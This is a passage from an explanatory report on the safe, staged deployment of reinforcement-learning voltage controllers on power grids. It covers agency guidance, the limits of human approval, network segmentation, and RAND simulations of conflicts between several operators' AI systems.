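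In March 2026, FERC approved 11 updated CIP standards that let companies use virtualisation, which means running several software-defined computers on shared hardware. This could help a utility test a new policy on a copy of its control system, or restore a clean copy after an attack. ERCOT says NERC may have to revise definitions in the CIP standards before grid operators can move protected systems to the cloud, where the hardware belongs to someone else. Allowing virtualisation doesn't by itself solve that problem.

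Under IEC 62443, the owner of a control system divides it into zones and controls every connection between them. For an RL controller, the training computers, the store of approved policies and the live controller could each have a zone, with only signed policy files allowed to pass from one to the next. This would protect the policy files on their way to the controller, but it wouldn't test how the policy responds to a false reading. AI standards don't yet provide such a test because, according to the CISA guidance, the current international ones are mostly written for ordinary IT systems. The EU's AI Act will require some grid AI to withstand attack, but it sets no minimum level of resistance.

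The US Energy Department did not help write the guidance. At a conference in November 2026, its cybersecurity director and an official from Argonne National Laboratory talked about using AI to model and defend the grid. MeriTalk reports that Argonne and other laboratories have a model that ran calculations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can. The department also has a five-year programme, Project Armor, to assess and strengthen energy sites. In their reported remarks, the officials gave no rules for AI that controls equipment. NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, a response to an earlier request from the department, also focus on the benefits of AI.

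### One voltage controller, from the test rig to the grid

The agencies recommend testing AI first on equipment built for the purpose, then on more realistic systems that aren't in service, and finally in production. They also advise utilities to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. The table applies this advice, in five stages, to a utility that wants an RL agent to set voltages across a region every five minutes. The guidance doesn't describe parallel running, but it is a natural step between testing a controller and relying on it.

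| Stage | Evidence needed before the next stage | Way back to manual control |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Few violations with true, false and missing readings; a comparison with the existing controller | None needed, because the agent isn't connected |
| Parallel running, no control | Safe proposals on live data, including during stressed periods | Turn off the agent; existing control continues |
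| Advice with human approval | Operators accept sound advice and reject corrupted advice | Ignore the advice and follow the usual procedure |
| Limited automatic action | The limits hold in every test; practice handovers work | Cut off the agent's commands; the old controller takes over |
| Wider authority | At least a year of limited operation; new attack tests | The same cut-off, with enough trained staff to run the region |

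The agencies advise a utility to ask first whether an established technology would be enough. The offline comparison helps answer that question. If the existing controller performs about as well and handles false readings better, the project should probably stop.

In parallel running, the agent receives live data and records what it would have done, while the existing controller runs the grid. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one decision in 10,000 would break a limit, the utility needs about 30,000 decisions without a violation. At one decision every five minutes, that takes 104 days. In practice it takes longer, because successive decisions happen in similar conditions and a summer of good results is weak evidence of how the agent would perform in winter. The existing controller also keeps correcting the voltage, so the agent is never tested in the conditions its own mistakes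 would create. The utility has to simulate those conditions, and any error in its grid model carries over into the result.

A few months of parallel running without incident are weak evidence that the agent is secure, but the utility can stage attacks safely during this period because the agent doesn't control anything. It can run a second copy of the agent, also without control, feed it falsified versions of the live readings and compare the two copies' proposals.

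Security changes most when the agent moves from giving advice to acting automatically. The agencies recommend that the OT network push data out to the AI system, so that the AI has no standing access to the network. This works as long as a person enters the commands. Once the agent acts on its own, its commands need a route into the network, and an intruder who takes over the agent gets that route too. The utility can reduce the danger by starting small, for example by letting the agent switch only the capacitor banks in one district, with the limits and checks described earlier.

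The guidance also asks operators to set thresholds at which a system reverts to control without AI. As with a safety filter, at least one of the measurements used for each threshold should come from a meter that the agent doesn't use. The old controller starts from the agent's last settings and may not be able to correct the voltage if, for example, transformer taps are near the end of their range. The utility should therefore rehearse handovers from difficult states as well as normal ones.

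The agencies want logs to record an AI system's actions under its own identity, separate from those of staff and other machines. The utility could then revoke the system's access without locking anyone else out. The logs would also help investigators distinguish the system's commands from those an intruder sent with a stolen staff login, though investigators couldn't tell from the logs whether the system had been misled.

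The agencies also advise operators to keep refining AI models with new data from their equipment and to validate them in simulation before deployment. For RL, the risk of poisoning is a reason to retrain offline, as suggested for microgrids. The utility should then test the new policy as it would a new controller, repeating the offline and parallel stages.

These safeguards don't help a utility that doesn't know it has a learned controller. Some OT devices now come with AI built in, and the agencies recommend contracts that make vendors disclose such features and let the operator disable them. They also want vendors to tell customers if they discover that the AI can take inappropriate action. Utilities could insist on all of these terms when they buy inverters, but a household has little power to negotiate over a battery.

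### How much an operator's approval is worth

The agencies propose human approval more often than any other safeguard. Approval takes too long for emergency load shedding, and an operator may not have enough time even for slower decisions. An agent that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, which would take 9.6 hours to review at two minutes each. If the agent proposes a change in only a tenth of the steps, review takes about an hour a day, but those proposals will tend to cluster when the grid is under stress and the operator is busiest.

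ERCOT suggests that large language models could recommend actions in emergencies, including load shedding. According to the CISA guidance, such models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology. ERCOT intends an operator to make the decision, but there is little difference between recommending an action and deciding on it if the operator has no time to disagree.

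The operator may see the same false data as the agent. The agencies suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors or even their own senses. An engineer in a power station can walk over to a machine and listen to it, but a control-room operator may be hundreds of kilometres from the equipment and would have to call someone at the substation or query a separate meter.

ERCOT's experience shows that bad inputs can persist without any attacker. Most of the price anomalies in its real-time market came from erroneous inputs to the software that schedules generation, and some problems could go unnoticed for over six months, even though a team at ERCOT was specifically responsible for finding such errors. A voltage error of similar size might show up much sooner than a pricing error.

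A utility should therefore test whether its operators reject harmful recommendations both when the readings on their screens are accurate and when false readings support the recommendations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators reject 80% in the first test but only 10% in the second. A utility that ran only the first test would expect 20% of harmful actions to get through, but an attacker who controls the readings would get 90% through.

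The habit of approving recommendations is harder to address than time pressure because it grows stronger as the agent improves. An operator who has approved hundreds of good recommendations has little reason to examine the next one closely. Frequent false alarms can also make operators less attentive. The agencies advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with how often real problems occur. A detector that checks every five minutes and gives a false alarm on 1% of checks produces about 1,050 false alarms a year. If one real attack occurs that year, nearly every alarm will be false. Reducing the rate to 0.01% leaves about 11 false alarms a year, few enough for operators to take each one seriously, but the less sensitive detector will miss more of the subtle attacks.

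A working group of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, spent from early 2022 to mid-2024 on a brochure about AI in grid operation for people who run power systems. CIGRE lists operators' growing mental workload among the problems that AI could help with, but the CISA guidance warns that false alarms from AI can add to that workload. The net effect will depend on the tool, so a utility should measure operators' workload during the advice stage.

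The software can also measure how often operators approve recommendations out of habit by occasionally inserting a deliberately bad one. If the operator approves it, the software blocks the command and records the approval. The share of these planted recommendations that operators approve is better evidence of whether they review recommendations carefully than a log showing that a human approved every action.

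The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Regular shifts without the agent would maintain those skills but give up some of the agent's benefit. Human approval is best suited to infrequent decisions that operators have plenty of time to check, such as the next day's substation changes. For small adjustments every five minutes, fixed limits probably protect the grid better than an operator who has to approve 288 of them a day.

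### Network segmentation and privileged workstations

A 2026 study by researchers at Michigan Technological University and the University of Michigan-Dearborn looked at ways to stop attackers who have already got in from getting further. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *How Insider Threats Reshape Cybersecurity Risks in Power Grids*, they simulated outsider and insider attacks on power transmission systems. Their model estimates how likely the system is to be in each of several states over the long run, and weighs those states by their consequences.

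Insiders reached the most harmful states in fewer and more probable steps. For example, an outsider with a 30% chance of getting past each of four barriers has a $0.3^4$, or 0.8%, chance of passing them all. An insider who starts past the first three has a 30% chance. The insider also leaves fewer traces, so a small number of suspicious events doesn't mean the risk is small.

The researchers compared several measures, including intrusion detection and firmware checks. Zero-trust segmentation, which divides a network into parts and checks every connection, including those from inside, did best overall, reducing modelled exposure to computer intrusions by 68.55%. Privileged access workstations, separate computers reserved for administrators' most sensitive work, reduced "cyber-physical coupling exposure" by 45.58%. This term presumably refers to the chance that an intrusion affects physical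 equipment.

However, segmentation improved the study's overall score by only 7.6%. That score combines several kinds of risk, and no single measure substantially reduced all of them. The ranking of measures also changed with the assumed mix of outsiders, insiders and compromised suppliers. These percentages are model results, so a real utility shouldn't expect 68.55% fewer break-ins.

Both measures would protect parts of an AI controller, although the study isn't about such systems. Segmentation could stop an intruder who has taken over an office computer from reaching the training data or the stored policies. A privileged workstation would make it harder to steal the account that installs a new policy or widens the agent's limits. Neither measure would correct a false reading from a legitimate meter. They would also do little against a developer whose job includes changing the training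 data, so a utility might require a second person to approve each new policy.

### When several operators adopt AI

A controller that passes all five stages can still cause problems later because the grid around it changes. RAND ran thousands of simulations of a power grid in which some operators used AI and others did not. Performance was good at first but declined across the grid once a critical mass of operators had AI. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to understand and respond to the unexpected moves. In its published account, RAND gives no figures for the decline and doesn't say whether the AI used RL.

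Conflicts can arise even if every operator uses the same good controller. Suppose $n$ identical controllers all read the same voltage deviation $x$, and each corrects half of it without knowing about the others:

$$x_{t+1}=\left(1-\tfrac{n}{2}\right)x_t.$$

With one controller, the voltage deviation halves at every step. With two it disappears in one step, and with three the voltage overshoots but the deviation still shrinks. Four controllers make the voltage swing back and forth without end, and five make each swing 50% larger than the last. Each controller would have passed a test on its own. This example is much simpler than RAND's simulation and involves a different kind of conflict, but in both cases the problem appears only when enough controllers are running.

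RAND proposes that regulators set up sandboxes where companies can test AI applications before connecting them to the grid. A sandbox would be most useful if it ran several companies' controllers together and fed false data to one of them, to see whether the others damp the disturbance or make it worse. A utility would also have to repeat the test when its neighbours change their controllers, so it would need to know about those changes.

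Commercial pressure may make companies reluctant to wait. The same RAND researchers modelled one very cold week in Europe and found that AI that adjusts heating and cooling in buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. NERC expects summer peak demand in North America to grow by 224 gigawatts over ten years, mostly because of new data centres, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter February 2026* (2026). Utility Dive quotes Jeremy Renshaw of EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, as saying that executives who were sceptical of AI five years ago now use it in innovative projects.

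RAND also wants regulators to make power companies report any use of AI in the electric system. If companies had to disclose whether a controller learns, what it can operate and whether a person approves its actions, neighbouring operators would know what to include in their tests. The reports would also give regulators a count of RL controllers in service, which they currently lack.
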